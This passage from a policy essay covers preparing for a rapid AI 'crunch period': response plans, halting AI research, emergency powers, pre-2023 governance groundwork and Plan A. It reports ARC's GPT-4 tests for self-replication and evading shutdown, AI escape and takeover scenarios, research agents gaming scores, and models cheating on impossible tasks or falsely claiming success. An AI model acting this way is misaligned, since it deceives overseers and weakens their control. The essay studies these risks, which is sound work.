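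These arrangements are useful to know in advance, but they are hardly a plan for a catastrophe, since the same ones apply to every incident from level two upwards. CISA stressed that the draft isn't a step-by-step manual and promised more specific plans later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The 2016 *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* is likewise, by its own description, a strategic framework and "not a tactical or operational plan". The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* list level five alongside FEMA's worst category of disaster, in which no level of government has the capabilities the response requires.

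A specific plan would have to settle matters that the framework leaves open, such as who may disconnect a regional electricity grid, which payments banks should restore first, and how officials would communicate if the telephone network failed. For an attack by AI agents, it would also have to say whether defenders may keep using the same developer's models. CISA has already run into trouble by leaving such details until later. *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency admitted missing a chance to prepare a response plan before a security incident of its own.

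### Halting AI-run research

A plan to halt AI-run research would specify an action more than a scenario. A government might want a halt because a system had escaped, spies had stolen a model, or tests suggested that the next model would be uncontrollable. Such a plan is therefore similar to an evacuation annex, and probably a better use of planners' time than a script for any one of those events.

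Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators agree on procedures beforehand, including ways to pause particular research workloads without switching off a whole data centre. They also want tools to verify that companies comply. Todd argues that taking an extra year just when AI becomes able to speed up its own development could reduce the risks a great deal for a relatively small delay. He expects political support to grow as AI becomes more powerful and probably less popular, and thinks a sudden event such as an AI escape could push governments to act. He therefore wants people to work out the terms of such a delay now.

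OpenAI's suspension in September 2026 shows that a company can stop much of its advanced work quickly. But OpenAI controlled its own computers and didn't have to prove to anyone else that the work had stopped. A national halt would require each company to believe that its competitors had stopped too, and an international one would require China to believe that American companies had stopped. Planners can settle within weeks who has to sign an order. Preparing to verify a halt takes much longer, so it should get most of the early effort.

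### What developers are rehearsing

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event (reprinted in Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and many people in the industry expected something major within six to twelve months. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* quotes OpenAI's reply that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

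According to the Axios story, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before the event. The companies don't expect regulation to pass now, but want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. This could help the public if legislators learn which measures would work. For instance, some politicians in both parties favour a compulsory off-switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. However, the companies would also benefit from laws that are easy for them to follow.

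The story describes political planning, so it is weak evidence of whether the companies are ready to help restore a city's water supply. OpenAI's exercises may cover this, and the company has built new safeguards since July. A developer could show more about its readiness by publishing who takes part in its exercises, including any power companies or hospitals, and what it changed as a result.

### When a specific plan is worth more

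Suppose a plan for one AI scenario would cut losses by 60 per cent in that scenario and do nothing in any other, while the same money spent on general capacity would cut losses by 25 per cent in every scenario. If all the scenarios are equally damaging, the plan reduces expected losses more than general capacity does only if its scenario has a probability above about 42 per cent (0.25 ÷ 0.6).

Nobody has measured these figures for AI emergencies. They aren't absurd, since studies of surgical checklists and of better management in Italian firms found effects at least this large, but neither study measured losses in a disaster.

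Splitting the budget between general capacity and a specific plan changes the answer if the first part of the money achieves the most. Suppose half the budget buys three-quarters of the effect that the full budget would have on either one. General capacity then cuts losses by 18.75 per cent in every scenario. In the planned scenario, the specific plan cuts the remaining losses by 45 per cent, for a total cut of about 55 per cent. The percentages below are the cuts in expected losses.

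| Chance of the planned scenario | Specific plan only | General capacity only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 25% | 22% |
| 30% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% | 52% |

On these assumptions, the mix is best when the scenario's probability is between about 17 and 80 per cent. If half the money bought only half of each effect, splitting the money would help much less, and a planner with a confident forecast would do better to fund only one.

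The 42 per cent threshold also moves with the other assumptions:

- If the planned scenario is three times as damaging as the others, it needs a probability of only about 20 per cent, because it would still account for more than 42 per cent of expected losses.
- If the specific plan also cuts losses by 10 per cent in other scenarios, as the year 2000 work did to some extent, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.
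- If there is only an even chance that officials will use the plan, the threshold rises to 83 per cent.

Planners often misjudge which crisis is coming, so a ministry that gives its most likely scenario a 50 per cent chance should check whether its decision would still hold at 25 per cent. On the figures in the table it would, because the mix does best at both probabilities.

The calculation assumes the two options cost the same, but they often don't. A page stating who may order a data centre to shut down costs almost nothing, so it's worth writing even for an unlikely event. The options may also depend on each other. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if food, medicine and electricity supplies can withstand it. This is a more general version of Maharaj's case for human backups. Without that general capacity, the 60 per cent might be nearer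 zero.

### Emergency powers and their limits

Broad emergency powers are a form of general capacity because a governor can use them in almost any crisis, which also makes them easy to abuse. An October 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. These laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they may let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

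During Covid-19, people argued about governors' emergency powers after governors had used them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The article proposes setting the limits for AI emergencies in advance. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

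The limits on scope and renewal seem right, and they suit plans for particular actions better than they suit general powers. A law that lets an official suspend specified research workloads leaves much less room for abuse than one that lets the official take over a data centre. The independent finding is harder to arrange. The article would not let a governor act on a company's internal warning without outside scrutiny, but that warning may be the only early sign of an escape. The article argues that governors could still respond in the first hours. A law could explicitly allow a short, easily reversible order on the company's warning alone and require the independent finding for anything longer.

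Fourteen days may also be too long. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow AI research everywhere except at a favoured company. If research had sped up tenfold by then, a company exempted for those two weeks could get months ahead of its rivals, and the legislature could not undo that lead by voting the order down afterwards. A halt order should therefore apply to every company above a published threshold from the first hour, and courts should be able to hear complaints about exemptions within a day or two.

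## What groundwork laid before 2023 did after ChatGPT

The closest precedent for the crunch period is the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when AI suddenly became urgent and officials wanted proposals they could use at once. Before the release, a small group of researchers had worked on the safety and governance of advanced AI, but few politicians had noticed. Within a year, the American president had signed a long executive order on AI and the British prime minister had hosted a summit on it.

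### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed 247 people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists circulate and amend their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power wants them. Occasionally a problem becomes pressing while the political mood favours action, and an advocate can attach a ready proposal to it. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it usually closes before anyone could work out a new proposal.

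He also explained why windows close. Politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or fail to agree and give up. The event that caught their attention may fade, or the people in office may change.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because researchers tend to identify a window once a proposal has passed through it. It also doesn't show that the proposal mattered, since officials might have come up with much the same measure themselves.

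### From one test to company policies

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Beth Barnes left OpenAI the next year to build a team at ARC that tested what AI models could do if they tried to escape human control. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, the company began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4. More than 50 took part, and ARC was among the testers.

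ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested whether the model could earn money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of this. The test was limited because ARC couldn't train the model for the task and didn't have the final version.

OpenAI would have used outside testers even without ARC, and it already had experts on cybersecurity and weapons. It seems much less likely that anyone would have tested for self-replication in 2022, because few people outside this circle took the idea seriously. Barnes and Christiano had also worked at OpenAI. By 2024 the idea no longer depended on them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company ran such tests itself, with no successes in 100 trials, and used some tasks Barnes's team had written. Her team had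 become METR, which investigated OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

The same work led to the first responsible scaling policies, the model for today's safety frameworks. Barnes's team proposed the idea, and Anthropic adopted it in September 2023, crediting the team with inspiring its policy. The next month, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit and listed responsible scaling first among the practices it hoped to see. Sixteen companies made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

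Companies under that much pressure would have published something anyway. Several had already made voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023, but these were general ones about testing and security. The earlier groundwork tied specific duties to measured capabilities, so people could later argue about whether a company had kept its word.

### A number in an executive order

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition), and to report their security measures and safety test results. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that amount, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

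OpenAI staff showed in 2018 how quickly the computing used in the largest training runs was growing. Others later argued that governments could regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical and few companies make them. But this idea was less developed than its use in the order suggests. The fullest case for it was a report by nineteen researchers, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarised in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* in early 2024, when the order was already in force.

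People carried the idea into government. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, in 2019 and joined the Biden White House in 2021. He recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), and Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on advanced chip exports to China. Matheny left in 2022 to run RAND. Politico later reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the order, particularly the section containing the threshold. RAND replied that its job was to research critical topics and share that research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

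Some compute threshold would probably have appeared without RAND. American officials first restricted chip exports in October 2022, before ChatGPT, so they were used to regulating AI through hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also points out that AI companies and several governments supported thresholds. RAND's drafts more likely affected how soon a workable rule was ready and how detailed it was.

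### The British taskforce

Britain had prepared more than most countries. The Centre for the Governance of AI had worked in Oxford since 2018. The British government said in its 2021 AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI system whose goals conflict with people's. That year Jess Whittlestone, a British researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments develop their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do.

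In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, to lead a £100 million taskforce. ARC's evaluation team was one of its first partners. Jade Leung, who had helped found the Oxford centre and then worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce later that year. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government.

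The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted Britain to lead on AI, so some sort of summit was likely even without the groundwork. The institute is better evidence of the groundwork's value. The G7 group of rich democracies responded to the same surge of attention with a process launched in Hiroshima in May 2023, which produced principles and a code of conduct, while Britain created an organisation that could hire scientists and test models. Britain also had Google DeepMind in London and Sunak's interest in AI, so earlier research was not the only reason for the difference.

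### Staff inside government, and the complaint about one network

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra worked, started a technology policy fellowship in 2021. It then gave $2.9 million to set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays experts to work temporarily in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. Many later got permanent government jobs.

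It is hard to trace any law to a fellow. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted one, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped write it. Without the fellows, Congress would still have hired some technical staff, but probably fewer with an interest in extreme risks.

Critics thought this gave one circle too much influence. Lazzaro (2023) repeated Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in key offices. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the connections in a letter to Matheny, who ran RAND, had a seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and sat on Horizon's board. Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million in 2023 and also funded Horizon, which placed fellows at RAND. Good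 Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates $10.5 million of this to the month of the executive order and says Matheny could decide how to spend it. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their opinions, and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Some of its fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

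These replies deal fairly well with the charge that donors gave orders. The letter was also a partisan document, written weeks before an election, and much of it concerns an alleged plan to censor Americans. The claim that the network served AI companies fits badly with California's SB 1047, a bill that people in the network promoted and OpenAI opposed. But the arrangement can cause trouble even if nobody gives orders. If people with the same funder write a proposal, advise the official who judges it and later run the tests it requires, a mistake they all make may go unnoticed at every stage. Opponents can also attack the proposal, the advice and the tests all at once.

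### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money, it kept the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and they could fire the chief executive even if investors lost money. This was the most serious attempt before 2023 to decide in advance who would have final authority over an AI company. Two of the directors had ties to the network, Helen Toner through her job at CSET and Tasha McCauley through her work with RAND.

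On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

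A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal didn't arise from concern about the safety of its products. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. It does show that the directors' legal power wasn't enough, because employees, the investor and the owner of the computers could each make the decision impossible to carry out. Toner later said that the directors had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to block it. She also said that the board, which was meant to supervise the company at such a time, had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

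With better preparation, the board could have agreed on a successor and written an explanation for the staff, which would have helped somewhat. But many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and no explanation would have removed that reason to want Altman back. Future overseers who may need to halt a project have to find out beforehand whether the engineers would obey and what they would lose by obeying.

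### SB 1047 and the revoked order

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, pay for outside audits and face legal liability for some catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, co-sponsored the bill through its political arm.

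Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that a rule based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a "false sense of security". Large companies and investors had also lobbied hard against the bill. His objection to the threshold has some merit. Even supporters of thresholds, such as the legal researchers at LawAI, accept that any figure will go out of date, and want officials to be able to change it quickly and often.

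Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The failed bill had made legislators familiar with the subject, as Kingdon's theory would predict, but SB 53 leaves out its strongest provisions, which were the shutdown requirement, the audits and the new liability.

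The opportunity for federal action passed more quickly. By early 2024, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were funding a campaign against strict rules. Representative Ted Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, but now said he would need to know the specific threat before he legislated. A RAND paper that Cruz quotes warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the executive order, and suggested that Congress consider permanent laws. Congress passed none, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

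Trump nearly signed an AI order of his own in May 2026 but backed off after lobbying by his former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn also reports that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI. A proposal can have public support and a finished text and still fail because the last people to speak to the president oppose it.

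### What lasted

| Groundwork | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ARC's tests for dangerous abilities | METR continues the work; developers run similar tests themselves |
| Computing thresholds | Gone from federal policy; in force in California and, at 10^25, in the European Union; due in New York in January 2027 |
| British testing body | Operating as the AI Security Institute under a different governing party |
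| Staff in government | Senior Biden advisers have left; some former fellows remain |
| Responsible scaling policies | Several developers have them; Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Weaker; the nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the company in a 2025 restructuring and still appoints its directors |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed; replaced by the narrower SB 53 |

Documents lasted only as long as someone in power wanted to keep them. The executive order was revoked in a day, and Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. But ideas from a document can outlive it because they are easy to copy. California law now includes the 10^26 threshold, although the governor vetoed the first bill that used it.

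Ideas got into government most quickly through people, but people were also the first to leave. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's senior AI staff had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. They can return, so their experience isn't lost, but they can't do much from outside in an emergency. Former fellows who hold permanent jobs, or are spread across both parties' offices, are less likely to lose their positions after an election.

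Institutions lasted best when they had their own staff and money and did something that the next government also wanted. The British institute survived a change of governing party in July 2024 and continued under a new name from the following February. OpenAI's board had a legal structure but depended on the people it supervised for information, staff and money.

These are the cases people remember. Nobody has counted the pre-2023 proposals that had no effect, so the list can't show how often groundwork succeeds. The successes also took time to prepare. When ChatGPT came out, CSET had existed for almost four years and ARC for nineteen months.

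Governments were slow even with this help. Biden's order and the Bletchley summit both came eleven months after ChatGPT. If a crunch period followed Chan and colleagues' figures, AI software would double in quality three times before a proposal moving at this speed arrived.

### Plan A, a proposal for the next window

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland, published a detailed proposal, AI 2040: Plan A. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains its purpose in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Alexander also describes Plan A as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's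 idea would turn out at least as well.

The plan is a deal between the United States and China to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040 and not 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, set out its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Both countries ban very fast progress driven by automated AI research.
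- Developers publish how they train their models, though customers' use stays private.
- Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal collapses, the data centres built since it began can be destroyed.

The last principle addresses the risk that a race restarted after the delay would go even faster, because computing power would keep growing during the deal and might be ten or a hundred times greater by then. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

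Neither country would have to trust the other, because only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, and nearly all existing ones are in data centres too large to hide. The planners estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5 per cent of these chips. They calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive, which is one reason they don't propose a much longer delay.

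The planners put the chance of anything like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it does. Asked why anyone needs a plan when governments will probably muddle through, he paraphrased Eisenhower's saying that plans are worthless but planning is everything. He thinks success depends heavily on how many possibilities people have worked through beforehand. The scenario therefore includes other routes, from unrestrained racing to shutting down all advanced AI development.

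A reader who commented on the announcement thought the politics were the plan's weakest part. The plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem, while most politicians treat them separately. The reader also pointed out that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which might be popular and simple to explain. Britain's 2023 summit gives the planners some support because the United States and China signed the same declaration there, but the declaration did not commit either country to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

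Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about the order of steps, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that this would slow both countries, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. An American law would also be easier to pass than a treaty, and could become the first part of one.

Timing is a harder problem. In the scenario, a president elected in 2028 makes the deal. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of that year, a few weeks before the new president takes office. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, according to Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on it. If engineers began in earnest in January 2027, they would finish between January 2028 and January 2029. The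 equipment would also help verify a shorter pause or a law limiting research in one country, so it would be useful even without Plan A.

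## Planning for the crunch period or doing safety research now

Most people who could write a good plan for the crunch period could be doing other useful work instead. An engineer who builds monitoring equipment for Plan A could be protecting a developer's models from theft, and a researcher who runs a war game could be studying why models deceive their users. Even a useful plan may be less valuable than the work people gave up to write it.

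### How many people the choice affects

According to one count, about 600 people worked in technical AI safety research in September 2025 and about 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The count mainly covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many university researchers and some Chinese groups. It probably also overstates the numbers at some broader institutes, where only some staff work on advanced AI.

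The count doesn't separate preparation for a crunch period from other policy work. The AI Futures Project, which later wrote Plan A, had about five staff. Other people in think tanks, companies and governments spend part of their time on preparation, so the total may be in the low hundreds, but that is a guess. Moving 30 technical researchers into planning would reduce technical research by about 5 per cent and might greatly increase the number of planners.

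Fellowships were on course to train between 2,000 and 2,500 new safety researchers in 2026, but experienced researchers who could supervise them were scarce. Moving a senior researcher to planning for a month therefore sets safety research back far more than moving a newcomer. Planning also needs experienced people, especially those who understand both AI models and government. A former diplomat who would never do technical research can plan while taking almost nothing away from safety research.

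### When to work on a future risk

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. His first consideration, which he called nearsightedness, was that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done that early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

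Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a field's direction helps more the sooner people do it, and a skill learned early is useful for longer. Ord thought one early hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work. He also noted that some research has to proceed in stages, but he was least sure how much this mattered. Gaining money and political influence early depends less on foreseeing the problem, because people can use them on whatever it turns out to be.

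Ord assumed, based on surveys of experts, that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. If the crunch period starts between 2027 and the early 2030s, his argument favours research more than it did in 2014. Researchers can now study models that probably resemble the ones they are worried about, and a student recruited today may barely finish training in time. Nearsightedness affects a detailed script for one AI emergency as much as it affects a narrow research project.

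Ord later added a reason for some early research that came from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, started from the fact that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives early, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra piece of work makes more difference. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra hour is then worth half as much once the total has doubled. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following 50:

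value of early-aimed work ÷ value of late-aimed work = P × A × T

P is how likely the early arrival is compared with the late one, A is how much better people can aim the work, and T is how much more total effort the late problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates, and the middle values were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at a late one, even though the early arrival was much less likely. In a second calculation, he assumed that effort today attracts more effort later, and work aimed at a late arrival came out about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates came from between five and eight people and varied widely, so he claimed little more than that neither kind of work is vastly better.

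The same reasoning applies to dates much closer together. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 per cent a year. If the total amount of safety research grows at that rate, about three times as much will exist by 2034 as by 2028. If a crunch period is equally likely in either year, extra work aimed at 2028 is then worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at 2034.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. If AI comes later, its final advance will probably be slower and institutions will have a better chance of coping. Work that makes a good future better, rather than preventing an AI takeover, helps only if people keep control, which is more likely if AI comes later.

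Funders can also spread their effort. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence to give artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) the best chance of going well. Real funders control only part of the money, and if one pays for planning, others may respond by funding less of it.

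### The case for research now

Today's models already need safety research, as the Hugging Face breach and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Fixing these models' faults is worthwhile even if a crunch period never comes. Some methods also carry over to later systems, as happened with the technique that taught a simulated figure to do a backflip.

Leaving alignment to later AI also depends on research done now. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. The plan requires that the first generation isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If it is, it can sabotage the research on all its successors. So people have to establish whether the first agents are trustworthy before the agents do most of the research.

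The people best able to plan are often among the best researchers. METR's team, for instance, could have spent weeks designing tests for dangerous abilities instead of assessing Anthropic. Research also provides some of the intended benefits of planning. Cotra's quick grantmaking after FTX collapsed drew on years of ordinary research.

The main argument against doing safety research now is that later AI may redo it for almost nothing. Ord mentioned better tools as one reason to wait, and in 2026 researchers could measure how good those tools had become.

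### What automated researchers could do in August 2026

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deceiving users, flattering them by agreeing with their mistakes, and revealing private information. The researchers did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme, using agents powered by the company's model Claude Opus 4.8.

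Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model. It received a score on public tests of the bad behaviour and posted the result where the other four could build on it. The experimenters hid one test for each problem from the agents. On all ten problems, the method that scored best on the public tests also improved the model on the hidden one. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

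Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than paying one researcher for eight hours. This excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models.

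The comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. More surprisingly, agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This result counts against the hope that today's researchers can help later AI by leaving it suggestions. However, both groups of agents had read the published research, most of it written by people.

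One experiment came closer to what might happen in a crunch period. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on this same audit, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave in situations the audit misses.

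Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems after the fixes, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100, although Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. The experimenters' check could miss falls of up to about 11 to 13 points. The experimenters also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these the agent repeated a run in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the reported results came from these attempts. They warned that a more determined cheat might be harder to catch.

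Every problem in the study already had a test that showed which methods worked better. An earlier Anthropic study concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from thinking up and trying out ideas to designing such tests. People who want their work to keep its value could therefore write good tests now, which would be both safety research and preparation for the crunch period.

### Research that is hard to check

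Much of alignment research has no test of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a new model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely put a possibly dangerous AI in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People are unreliable at such judgements, so agents trained to win human approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

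People can also introduce errors when they combine results. Suppose five studies each have a one in ten chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and a false assumption would make all five wrong, the chance is at least 5 per cent. Agents that are copies of one model are likely to share assumptions. Human researchers also share assumptions, but they have usually had different training.

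The argument is theoretical, and human safety research also contains undetected errors, but there is some evidence of the tendency the argument describes. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. People caught this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, because automated researchers could also do a huge amount of work to improve how people check AI.

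On this evidence, research on well-measured faults is the most likely to lose its value when better agents arrive, although it protects users until then. Research on how to check AI's work is a better use of people's limited time, because the safety of everything agents do later depends on it.

### Problems that can't wait for later AI

Someone could accept all this and still think that only alignment needs advance preparation. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought consider the argument that if superintelligent AI turns against people, no other problem will matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve the other problems. They agree that some work can wait. Looking for new drugs by hand, for example, will achieve little once AI can do it much faster.

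Some dangers will arrive before the AI that could help us deal with them. A few people might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company, and they would then also control the more powerful AI that everyone else was counting on. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

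Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. They could promise now that whoever wins will share, but the winner will have no reason to make that promise afterwards. The winner might also break the promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such a commitment credible is very hard. AI researchers can also use their influence now by refusing to work for a reckless company, but this threat will lose most of its force once AI can do their jobs.

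Other early work affects whether people will use AI's help at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Cotra, want governments to relax the rules that keep officials from using the best models. They would also start early on work with long lead times, such as negotiating treaties. They would mostly leave nanotechnology and technology for altering people's preferences until later, with a few experts monitoring them.

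They don't estimate how much any of this would help, and a problem that can't wait may still be impossible to solve in advance. But much of the work suits diplomats, lawyers and officials, so it would take little time away from technical research.

### A break-even calculation

We can use a simple model with illustrative figures to compare planning with doing safety research now. Suppose the safety research people could do before the crunch period is worth 100 units, and preparing means giving up 5 of them. In return, preparation has an even chance of saving two months of a twelve-month crunch period, because people would already know who decides, which AI systems they may use and where the money will come from.

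If W is the value of all the safety work done during the crunch period, and people do that work at a steady rate, then two months of it are worth a sixth of W. A 50% chance of saving two months is worth a twelfth of W, which is more than 5 units if W is more than 60. Preparation is therefore worthwhile if the crunch-period work is worth at least about three-fifths as much as all the research that came before it.

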